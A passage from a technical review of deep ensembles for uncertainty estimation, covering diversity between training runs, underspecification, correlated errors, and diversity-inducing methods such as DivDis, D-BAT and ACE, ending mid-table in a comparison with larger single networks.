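Separate runs diverged 2.5 times as much as checkpoints from a single run and 11 times as much as samples from the diagonal Gaussian. On distorted CIFAR-10 photographs, the gap widened as the distortion increased. Fort and colleagues think this explains why deep ensembles did well in Ovadia and colleagues' comparison, since averaging nearly identical networks cannot reduce their overconfidence.

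Even separate runs are far from independent. If two networks have accuracy a, err independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong classes, the share of images on which they differ is

2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² × (C − 2)/(C − 1),

where C is the number of classes. The first term covers images that only one network gets right, and the second covers images on which they make different mistakes. Fort and colleagues found that separate runs did not reach this limit. Figures from D'Amour and colleagues give an idea of the shortfall on ImageNet. They trained 50 networks of a standard type, ResNet-50, with different seeds and an average accuracy of 75.9%. Two of these networks differed on 16% of the photographs on average, whereas independent errors would give about 42%.

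### Starting weights and data order

Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the examples separately and found that both contributed to diversity, but the starting weights mattered more. Data order had a larger effect when training took larger steps. On graphics processors, two runs with the same starting weights and data order still ended with different predictions, probably because of tiny differences in rounding. On Google's TPU chips, such runs produced identical networks.

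The ranking may not hold for language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters and found that varying either the starting weights or the data order alone gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, with data order helping slightly more. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources contributed independently, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Each estimate comes from only five runs, so the differences are uncertain, but the results suggest that a small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation, whatever its source.

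### Ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference

A theoretical argument for treating the differences between runs as a measure of uncertainty comes from Bayesian statistics. One starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights, and updates it with the training data to get a posterior. The ideal prediction averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by their posterior probability, and the spread of those predictions is the epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network.

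Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, show under which assumptions an ensemble approximates it. Training often adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. If the prior for each weight is a bell curve around zero with variance 1/λ, minimising this loss means finding a local peak of the posterior. Each member θₘ is such a peak, and the ensemble replaces the posterior with M equal spikes:

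p(θ | data) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ δ(θ − θₘ).

Here δ is a distribution that puts all its probability on a single point. On this reading, many Bayesian networks represent the area around one peak in detail, while an ensemble represents several peaks with a single point at each. The divergences on house numbers suggest that covering several peaks adds more diversity than covering the area around one.

The main objection to treating an ensemble as a sample from the posterior is that training runs are not random draws. Random draws would land in each basin in proportion to its total posterior probability, which depends on the basin's width as well as its peak posterior density. A training run ends in whichever basin descent reaches from its starting point, and the ensemble weights every endpoint equally. A basin might contain 90% of the posterior probability but attract only half of the runs. The amount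 of disagreement between networks is therefore not guaranteed to correspond to a probability, and users need to check it against real errors.

Hoffmann and Elster call the spikes a "crude approximation" because they have no width, which can make the estimate of epistemic uncertainty much too small. They propose replacing each spike with a narrow bell curve over the weights of the last layer. This change can be made after ordinary training and adds a term to the epistemic variance that shrinks toward zero as the amount of data grows.

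### How much diversity one basin can supply

If diversity requires several basins, the members' starting weights matter. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay in one basin. People usually build ensembles of large models this way because pretraining several is expensive.

Two networks share a basin if a weighted average of their weights works about as well as the networks themselves. Separately trained networks fail this test. When Lion and colleagues mixed the weights of five CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy fell by 72 percentage points. Some of this drop could be due to units that do the same job in different positions. Reordering the units to match reduced the drop to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but it remained above 40 points on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

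Lion and colleagues built an ensemble within one basin by training one network part of the way, making five copies, and finishing training each copy with a different data order. In a second version, they also used distillation, training each copy to imitate the outputs of a different member of an ordinary deep ensemble.

| Accuracy in % | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member of the deep ensemble | 93.01 | 73.44 | 55.36 |
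| Five networks in one basin | 94.17 | 75.92 | 59.83 |
| Five networks in one basin, with distillation | 94.46 | 77.56 | 62.61 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 94.43 | 78.15 | 62.85 |

Without distillation, the single-basin ensemble achieved just over half of the deep ensemble's gain on CIFAR-100. With distillation, it came close to the deep ensemble on all three datasets. Lion and colleagues conclude that one basin contains enough diversity for competitive accuracy, although their method of finding it requires an existing deep ensemble. They consider this consistent with the results of Fort and colleagues, who sampled around finished solutions rather than branching off earlier in training. The gap between the single-basin and deep ensembles was larger for vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

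This evidence is weaker for uncertainty than for accuracy. Distillation raised the average accuracy of the single-basin members on CIFAR-100 from 73.5% to 75.3%. Averaging their predictions then added 2.2 points, about the same as without distillation. For the deep ensemble, averaging added 4.7 points. Most of the improvement from distillation seems to come from better members rather than more disagreement among them. Lion and colleagues also found that diversity fell as the members became easier to merge.

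Distance in weight space can be a misleading measure of how much fine-tuned models differ in their predictions. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) adapted a pretrained model to predict brain-scan recordings, using 15 seeds. The weight changes from different seeds were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, yet the changes they caused in the predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The weight changes were almost orthogonal because the method represents each one as the product of two smaller matrices. One of these matrices starts out random and hardly changes in training, so the weight changes point in different directions regardless of their effect on the predictions. The part of the prediction specific to each seed had a correlation of −0.003 with the brain recordings, so it was essentially noise. Adding seeds stopped helping after about 12 members,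 but adding a member built on a different pretrained model still improved accuracy.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They looked for these differences with stress tests, each of which checks a particular kind of behaviour that ordinary test data don't cover.

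Their 50 ImageNet networks had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which networks would be most accurate on pixelated ones, so a developer could not have used it to choose among them. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, accuracy varied only slightly between networks, but two networks gave different labels for 51% of the photographs.

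A similar effect appeared in medical imaging. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, changing only the random starting values for fine-tuning. They tested the networks on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more among the networks on these images than on the standard test set. Two networks with nearly the same calibration on the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one.

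Seeds can also affect which shortcuts a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models to score how similar two sentences are, using five pretraining runs with 20 fine-tuning runs each. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The correlation between how strongly a model associated professions with women and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

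Networks trained from different seeds also differ in how well they recognise unfamiliar images. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. In the most extreme case, with a detector called RankFeat, the share of unfamiliar images that also passed ranged from 47% to 85% across five seeds. With plain softmax confidence, the share for photographs of wild plants and animals ranged from 56% to 61%, although the five networks' ImageNet accuracies were within 0.21 percentage points of one another. Averaging the networks' internal features or class scores before applying the detector improved detection and made it less dependent on the seed.

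In all these cases the networks differ where the training data don't sufficiently constrain them, so disagreement within an ensemble may reveal the problem. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failures, where the wrong behaviour improves performance on the data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helps to predict cancer in the training images and in test images from the same clinics, so networks are likely to learn to use it whatever their seed. If a doctor marks a harmless lesion, the members may all classify it as cancer.

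### What a new seed leaves unchanged

*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines a direct measure of shared failure called average wrong agreement, which is the share of comparisons between two members in which both give the same wrong label. Figures from D'Amour and colleagues imply a minimum for ObjectNet. Two ResNet-50 networks gave the same label for 49.1% of the photographs, but the average accuracy was 25.9%, so they must have agreed on a wrong label for at least 23.2%. If their errors were independent and evenly spread over the classes, this share would be below 0.1%.

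D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. It was twice as accurate on ObjectNet, at 52.0%, but the minimum was still 22.7%. The larger networks all started from the same pretrained weights, which probably made them more alike.

Networks trained from different seeds can still get the same inputs wrong. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), twelve training runs with various seeds and amounts of data were all right on 92.0% of 1,000 test items and all wrong on 1.8%. The result depended on the run for only the remaining 6.2%. The 18 items that every run got wrong made up about half of the final system's 35 errors, and no vote among the runs could have corrected them. An item can be this hard because the training data lack similar examples or because the labels are wrong. If annotators consistently confuse two classes, every member of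 the ensemble learns to confuse them too.

Language models that grade other models' answers also make correlated errors when they differ only in seed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) trained two such judges from one base model with different seeds, and the correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed's judge to the panel increased the effective number of judges by only 0.11.

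The architecture can also suppress disagreement. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined graph neural networks, which process data such as road maps by passing information between connected points. This makes predictions for neighbouring points similar. Members trained with different seeds reached different solutions but made nearly the same predictions on every dataset in the study. On one traffic dataset, a Bayesian network that sampled weights around a single solution gave useful uncertainty estimates, so combining several separate solutions is not always the better strategy.

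Another shared cause is simplicity bias, neural networks' tendency to learn simple patterns first and neglect more complex ones if the simple ones work well enough. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) gives evidence that members can still disagree despite this bias. It reports on ensembles trained on handwritten digits whose colour perfectly indicated the class, then tested on a digit left out of the training data. The members were almost fully confident and contradicted one another on nearly every image. A likely explanation is that colour alone was enough to solve the training task, so training hardly constrained the networks' answers when colour gave no guidance. A misleading colour is more dangerous, because members that have all learned the same colour rule will make the same mistake.

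A simple cue can also be partly valid, which makes it harder to remove. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find tumours in prostate tissue from 14 patients. They used infrared images, which contain rich chemical information, and ordinary colour images of the same tissue after staining. The infrared networks were less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 83.9%. They relied mostly on overall chemical composition and made little use of tissue structure. When Oh and colleagues removed all spatial detail from the images and retrained the networks, infrared accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, while accuracy on the stained images fell by more than 20%.

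The infrared images contained the missing information. Oh and colleagues used another network to convert them into artificial stained images, and classifiers trained on these reached 83.2%. The results are averages over 15 divisions of the patients into training and test groups, so the failure persisted under a larger change than a new seed. Three newer architectures raised accuracy by only 0.9 to 2.5 points. The study is small, and its labels came from the stained images, which may have favoured networks trained on them.

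Oh and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five output heads on one shared network, with a penalty that pushed the heads to differ. This improved accuracy by 3.2 points, while combining the infrared images with the artificial stained ones improved it by 8.3 points.

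## Training networks to disagree on purpose

If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, a classifier can label them all correctly by recognising either the animal or the background. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) use this example in *Diversify and Disambiguate* to introduce a method for finding a classifier of each kind. They also argue that an ordinary ensemble is not enough, because simplicity bias affects every member. If the background is the easier cue, all the members are likely to call a cow in the desert a camel.

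Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. They removed every training photograph in which the bird and background did not match, then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations. An ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, worse than guessing. When they used some labelled test photographs to pick the better of the two networks, the score rose only to 36.0%.

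They also cite a medical case in which many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier that has learned to look for the drain will do worse on patients who have not been treated yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Average scores can hide such failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that networks with higher accuracy on familiar data are usually more accurate on standard benchmarks of unfamiliar data too, but that this pattern does not hold on coherent subsets of those benchmarks.

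Researchers have tried to make the members differ by changing the training. Some add a term to the loss that rewards differences on the labelled training data. Others reward disagreement only on unlabelled data from the new setting.

### Rewarding diversity on the training data

The argument for a diversity term starts from an identity. For log loss,

loss of the ensemble = average loss of the members − D,

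where D is never negative and is zero when all members make the same prediction. If the average loss of the members stays the same, more diversity means a better ensemble. Older methods exploit this successfully. A random forest, for example, combines decision trees that each see only part of the data and of the input features, which makes every tree worse but the forest better.

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) examined whether the same trade works for neural networks. They trained 574 ensembles, mostly of four networks, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. Each ensemble's loss included one of four measures of diversity, including D and the mutual information between member and label. The weight on this term determined whether training encouraged or discouraged diversity, and how strongly.

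The effect of encouraging diversity depended on the size of the networks. Of 86 ensembles of small networks, such as the eight-layer ResNet 8, 73% improved. Of 134 ensembles of larger networks, such as ResNet 18, 61% became less accurate and 29% did not change significantly. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet 18 networks was 71.5% accurate. A moderate diversity term lowered this to 71.1% and a strong one to 70.2%.

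Discouraging diversity had roughly the opposite effect. It harmed 56% of the small-network ensembles, but 74% of the large-network ensembles performed as well as before or better.

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how many predictions are already confident and correct. Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99. The ensemble's log loss, with natural logarithms, is 0.01. If the diversity term pushes one member down to 0.60, the average probability falls to 0.89 and the ensemble's loss rises to 0.11. D rises by 0.02, but the members' average loss rises by 0.125. The other three members can't make up for this, because they are already at 0.99 and no probability can exceed 1.

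The trade can lower the ensemble's loss when the members are unsure. Suppose there are two classes and all four members give the correct one a probability of 0.4, so the ensemble's loss is 0.92. If the diversity term moves two members to 0.7 and the other two to 0.2, their average loss rises from 0.92 to 0.98, but D rises from 0 to 0.18, so the ensemble's loss falls to 0.80. Small networks make many such unsure predictions, whereas large classifiers are confident and correct on most familiar inputs.

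A diversity term would do no harm if it changed only predictions that would otherwise be wrong, but such a term would amount to a perfect error detector. Abe and colleagues examined the test images on which the term had increased diversity the most and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly, whether the networks were small or large. Their explanation also predicts that large networks will tolerate diversity terms in regression, where one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Their experiments confirmed this.

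The pattern also held for log loss, Brier score, calibration and accuracy on a newer test set for CIFAR-10. These all measure how good the predictions are. An ensemble could lose a little accuracy and still give better warnings on unfamiliar inputs, so the results do not rule out diversity terms for a system whose main purpose is to refer cases to a human.

Ensemble members can also differ without a loss term that rewards disagreement if they have different architectures. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. When their members were equally good on average, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of one architecture. Using stronger networks helped much more, even though the strongest networks made nearly the same predictions as each other.

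A penalty on similarity can help when an ensemble consists of several output heads on one shared network, because the heads tend to become almost identical. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) penalized correlations between the heads' internal activations. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, this increased the variance among the heads' predictions from 0.00005 to 0.0093 without reducing accuracy, compared with a variance of 0.0221 for a deep ensemble. With a frozen ResNet-18 as the shared network, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.912, compared with 0.892 for heads with a penalty on similar weights. The penalty restores some of the diversity that heads lose by sharing a network and that separately trained networks already have.

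*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) examines tasks on which human annotators disagree. It finds that whether a diversity term should encourage or discourage disagreement among the networks depends on the structure of the annotators' disagreement.

In the cows and camels example, encouraging networks to disagree on the training data is counterproductive. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds give the same label to every training photograph, so a term that penalises agreement on those photographs penalises the pair of classifiers we want. Concentrating on hard training examples does not solve the problem either. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), this either leads to the same solutions as ordinary random ensembles or runs into misleading cues.

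### Asking for disagreement on unlabelled data

The two classifiers disagree on photographs of cows in the desert and camels on grass. Unlabelled photographs of this kind may be easy to collect, and two methods from 2022 use them to separate the cues.

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis. It trains one network with several heads, usually two, so its members are not separately trained networks. The loss has three parts:

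Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

The first part is the ordinary loss of each head fᵢ on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predicted labels across the unlabelled photographs. The third is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that keeps each head's overall label frequencies close to an expected distribution p(y), which stops a head from lowering the second part by calling every new photograph a cow. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third parts.

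In uncertainty estimates, high mutual information means that the members disagree on an input. In DivDis, mutual information measures how well one head's label predicts another's over a whole set of inputs, and zero means that the labels are statistically independent.

Suppose a set of 100 unlabelled photographs contains 25 of each combination of animal and background. If one head recognises animals and the other backgrounds, each of the four pairs of labels occurs 25 times, and the mutual information is zero. If both heads recognise the background, it is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if the heads always give opposite labels, because each label then reveals the other. DivDis therefore does not reward a head for giving opposite labels to the other head while using the same cue.

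After training, someone has to choose a head. Lee and colleagues propose three ways:

- Label the photographs on which the heads differ most, and keep the head with the highest accuracy on them.
- Label a random sample, which takes more labels because the heads agree on many of the photographs.
- Have a person inspect heat maps that show which part of a training image each head relies on, which requires no labels from the new setting.

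On the Waterbirds task without mismatched training photographs, DivDis reached 82.4% on the worst combination and the ordinary ensemble reached 34.8%, with two members each. Using labels to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble had achieved only 36.0%, so most of the improvement must come from training the members to disagree. In another test, Lee and colleagues trained on images that paired a handwritten 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck, then tested on images with random pairings. Existing methods identified the vehicle no better than chance, while DivDis exceeded 75% and needed only one label to find the right head. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, DivDis was 90.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images.

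It did less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the misleading cue was strong but imperfect. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a method called JTT. But JTT needed labels for the misleading cue to tune its settings, and without them its accuracy fell to 40.6%.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, with separate networks. The first network trains in the ordinary way. The second trains on the same labelled data with an added penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data. For two classes, the penalty on one input is

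−log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. The expression in brackets is the chance that labels drawn from the two networks would differ. If both networks give the same class a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 3.9 with natural logarithms. It is 0.69 if both give 50/50, and close to zero if they are confident of opposite answers. Further networks train in the same way against all the earlier ones. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training two networks at once, but found this unstable.

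They analysed a simplified case in which two binary cues, such as colour and shape, always match in the labelled data. They proved that the second network will use the cue that the first ignores, provided that the unlabelled data contains the cues in other combinations.

The table gives test accuracy in percent for ordinary training and then for the better of two D-BAT networks. In the first three tasks, the easier cue predicted every training label but was useless on the test data.

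| Task | Unlabelled images from the test setting | Other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour matches the class | 12.3 → 90.2 | 27.1 → 90.1 |
| Clothing next to a digit | 52.9 → 94.8 | 52.9 → 89.0 |
| Vehicles next to a digit | 50.0 → 73.3 | 50.0 → 58.0 |
| Water birds and land birds | 86.0 → 88.7 | not tested |
| Everyday items in a new visual style | 50.4 → 51.1 | 51.7 → 51.7 |
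| Tumours from a new hospital | 80.3 → 93.1 | 80.3 → 88.8 |

The gains are largest on datasets where the experimenters had built in a false cue that perfectly predicted the training labels. Among the natural datasets, only the tumour images show a large improvement, and that improvement is smaller when the unlabelled images come from a different hospital than the test images.

D-BAT can also make an ensemble less confident on unfamiliar inputs, because confident but opposite answers average out to about 50/50. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five of CIFAR-10's ten classes and tested them on CIFAR-100. Ordinary deep ensembles often gave one of the five classes a probability above 0.9, although none of the five was correct. The D-BAT ensembles' highest probability was usually below 0.7. On familiar images, the D-BAT ensembles were 91.2% accurate and the deep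 ensembles 92%.

D-BAT had an advantage in this comparison because it used CIFAR-10's other five classes as unlabelled data. It had therefore already trained its networks to disagree on photographs similar to the CIFAR-100 test images, although the classes were different.

### When forced disagreement finds the wrong cue

DivDis and D-BAT reward different amounts of disagreement. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed that DivDis works best when the cues conflict on half of the unlabelled inputs, because the two correct classifiers are then statistically independent. D-BAT works best when the cues conflict on all of them.

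If all the unlabelled photographs show cows on sand or camels on grass, an animal classifier always gives the opposite answer to a background classifier. The mutual information between their answers is as high as possible, so DivDis penalises this correct pair. If half the photographs are ordinary, D-BAT penalises the same pair for agreeing about cows on grass. In experiments with digits and vehicles, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix of unlabelled images moved away from a method's optimum. Adjusting the strength of the penalty or adding more hypotheses did not recover the lost accuracy.

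Pagliardini and colleagues describe another failure, in which the second network learns to disagree with the first only on the unlabelled images. This can happen when those images are easy to tell apart from the training images, for instance because they come from a different camera. The second network then satisfies the penalty without learning a new cue.

Disagreement alone also leaves far too many possibilities. Twenty unlabelled photographs with two possible labels each allow over a million labellings, and a large enough network could produce any of them while fitting the training data. Benoit and colleagues proved that for N inputs there can be 2N − 1 hypotheses that differ from one another on at least half of the inputs, none of which is right on more than half of them. In practice two hypotheses often suffice, so the useful ones must come from the network's tendency to learn certain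 patterns, which depends on its architecture and pretraining.

The experiments support this. On Waterbirds and the images of everyday items, replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no combination was best on both datasets. Adding hypotheses did not recover the lost accuracy on Waterbirds, where D-BAT with the second-best combination scored 57.1% with either two or five hypotheses.

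The best architecture can depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues split CIFAR-10's classes into two groups and kept the labelled data fixed. With one set of unlabelled images, D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy with a simple fully connected network and 56.7% with a ResNet-18. With another set, it reached 55.4% and 77.0%. The researchers constructed these sets to produce this reversal, so it may be less extreme in practice.

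All these scores assume that someone always picks the best hypothesis. If none of the hypotheses uses the right cue, labels for choosing among them don't help, but averaging their predictions can sometimes still give the right answer. Suppose one member gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 to three classes, another gives 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, and the second class is correct. Both members are wrong, but the average gives the second class 0.45 and each of the others 0.275. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports many such corrections in WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. Its theoretical analysis attributes them to combining many different misleading cues, which weakens the influence of each. Averaging would not help an ensemble whose members all rely on the background, because the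 members must be misled in different ways.

### Selective disagreement

A more recent method, described in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), depends less on the mixture because it requires disagreement on only some of the unlabelled inputs. It amplifies the small differences that a network's heads already have, where those differences are largest. The user supplies a lower bound on the share of unlabelled inputs on which the cues conflict.

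With a batch of 100 unlabelled photographs, two heads and a lower bound of 10%, the computer ranks the photographs by the probability that the first head predicts "cow" and the second "camel", which is the product of the two heads' probabilities. It takes the top five and trains the heads on these labels as if they were correct. It does the same for the five photographs with the highest probability of the opposite pair. The other 90 photographs have no effect on the disagreement term. The computer selects photographs again after each update, and the bound rises gradually from zero to its final value during training.

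The heads can therefore agree about ordinary cows on grass without a penalty. In theory, the correct pair of classifiers achieves the lowest possible loss whenever the bound is no higher than the true rate at which the cues conflict. With DivDis, the correct pair does so only if the cues are independent in the unlabelled data, and with D-BAT only if the cues always conflict.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets, with conflict rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% was best when the true rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it was the best method at rates of 50% and above and did poorly below that. So the user still needs a rough idea of how often the cues conflict, though guessing too low is less harmful than guessing too high. The loss on held-out unlabelled data can help with this choice, so the user doesn't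 need labels from the new setting to tune the method.

They also tried ACE on measurement tampering, where a model must distinguish real successes from cases where someone has manipulated the measurements to indicate success. ACE was competitive with existing methods without using the untrusted measurements that those methods rely on. Two of the six researchers work at the company AlignedAI, and a patent on the method is pending.

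### Information the methods require

A plain deep ensemble needs only labelled training data, whereas all the alternatives need something more, even if only a setting to tune.

| Method | Members | Additional information for training | How to get a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Separate networks | None | Average |
| Diversity term in the loss | Networks trained together | A suitable weight for the term | Average |
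| DivDis | Heads on one network | Unlabelled data in which the cues are roughly independent; expected label frequencies | Choose a head with a few labels or by inspection |
| D-BAT | Networks trained one after another | Unlabelled data in which the cues mostly conflict | Average, or choose with a few labels |
| ACE | Heads trained together | Unlabelled data and a lower bound on how often the cues conflict | Choose with a few labels, or use all heads to estimate uncertainty |

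For safety, the need for unlabelled data is the most serious restriction. A hospital can collect its own scans before installing a classifier, but nobody can collect examples of an unforeseen situation. D-BAT's results with other unlabelled images suggest that the data need not match the new setting exactly, but the improvement on vehicles shrank from 23 points to 8 when the unlabelled images showed no cars or trucks.

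One way around the restriction is to create the unfamiliar inputs artificially. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) does this for satellite and aerial images. Its method blurs each training image with a probability of 30%, trains several heads to classify the sharp images correctly, and rewards them for disagreeing on the blurred ones. This can teach the heads to disagree when an image is degraded, but it would not teach them to treat a cow and the grass behind it as separate cues, because a blurred photograph still contains both.

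## Ensembles compared with one larger network

The computation used for an ensemble could instead be used for a single larger network. Most of the tests described so far compared an ensemble with one network of the same size as its members. They show that the ensemble is better, but not whether this is because it combines several networks or because it uses more computation.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether an ensemble has any advantage over one network of about the same accuracy. They used ten architectures for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, with five training runs of each, and combined four or five runs into an ensemble. For comparison, they added networks that other researchers had already trained: 137 for CIFAR-10, covering 32 architectures, and 78 for ImageNet.

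They tested the networks on three kinds of shifted images:

- CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are newer test sets, whose makers repeated the procedures behind the original ones. Networks are usually less accurate on them.
- CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but contains shrunken ImageNet photographs.
- CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C contain the original photographs with artificial blur, fog, noise and other distortions.

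All of these sets keep the classes from the training data, so every image still has a correct label that the networks know.

### Disagreement at equal levels of uncertainty

The usual explanation for why ensembles can detect distribution shift is that the training data constrain the members less on unfamiliar inputs, so their predictions differ more. If this is right, disagreement should be higher on shifted images even when the individual members' confidence is no lower.

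To check this, Abe and colleagues needed to separate disagreement from the members' own uncertainty. They used a measure that is simpler than entropy,

U(p) = 1 − Σₖ p(k)².

This is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the distribution p would differ. It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and 0.5 when two classes have probability 0.5 each. With pₘ for the prediction of member m and q for the average of all M predictions, as before, the ensemble's uncertainty splits into two parts:

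U(q) = (1/M) Σₘ U(pₘ) + V.

The first part is the members' average uncertainty. The second, V, is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. As with the entropy split, either part can change without the other.

As in earlier work, V was higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones. When Abe and colleagues compared only images on which the members' average uncertainty was the same, the difference almost disappeared. It was about 1% for five WideResNets tested on CINIC-10 and for five AlexNets tested on ImageNetV2.

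An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose that, for ordinary and shifted images alike, V averages 0.02 on easy images and 0.10 on hard ones, where each member's own prediction is uncertain. If 10% of the ordinary images and 40% of the shifted ones are hard, V averages 0.028 on the ordinary set and 0.052 on the shifted set. Disagreement nearly doubles, but only because the shifted set contains more hard images.

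Abe and colleagues repeated the comparison for the other ensembles and test sets, using both V and the entropy-based measure of disagreement. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffled ordinary and shifted images together 100 times and recalculated the difference each time. Most differences were small or not significant. Some exceptions occurred with artificially distorted images, such as for a DenseNet under the strongest noise, but they did not follow a consistent pattern across networks, so Abe and colleagues gave more weight to the natural shifts. The result is therefore weakest for artificial distortions, where Ovadia and colleagues had found ensembles to be best calibrated.

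A measure of missing knowledge should be higher where data are missing, even if the noise is the same. Abe and colleagues showed this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a curve and gives a variance that grows with distance from the data. They fitted it to 25 points between 0 and 5, with noise that varied along the curve. Between −5 and 0, where there were no data, the variance due to missing data was much higher than between 0 and 5, even where the noise was the same.

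For these shifts, disagreement adds very little to the members' average uncertainty when detecting shifted images. The control compares ordinary images with shifted ones, so it does not test whether disagreement helps find errors. Among equally uncertain images, disagreement could still be higher on those the ensemble gets wrong.

### The gain from averaging

Abe and colleagues then considered what disagreement does measure. There is an exact answer for the Brier score. If c is the correct class, the Brier score of member m is

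Σₖ pₘ(k)² − 2pₘ(c) + 1.

Averaging this over the members gives

(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k)² − 2q(c) + 1.

The ensemble's own Brier score is

Σₖ q(k)² − 2q(c) + 1.

Subtracting the last line from the one before cancels every term that contains the correct class:

mean member score − ensemble score = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k)² − Σₖ q(k)² = V.

So disagreement equals the improvement from averaging, on every single input. (The main text of the paper prints this equation with the sign reversed, which would mean that averaging makes the score worse. The derivation in its appendix has the correct sign.)

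Suppose an ensemble has two members and the only classes are A and B. One member gives A a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, so V, the variance of their probabilities summed over both classes, is 0.08. If A is correct, the members' Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26, and the ensemble scores 0.18. If B is correct, the members score 1.62 and 0.50, which average 1.06, and the ensemble scores 0.98. The ensemble improves on the average by 0.08 in both cases, although its prediction is far worse in the second. V depends only on the members' predictions, so it can be calculated without the label but doesn't measure how wrong the ensemble is.

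Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members never gives a worse score than the members get on average, whether the score is log loss or the Brier score. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, a 2025 paper about forecasting El Niño, calls this guarantee perhaps the most important property of deep ensembles. But the guarantee applies only to a comparison with the members, and a larger network might improve the score just as much.

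Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a similar network with wider layers. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. In a second comparison, they tested an ensemble of VGG-11 networks, an older and simpler architecture, on CINIC-10. The table also includes two control models from the second comparison.

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Shifted test set | Accuracy on it |
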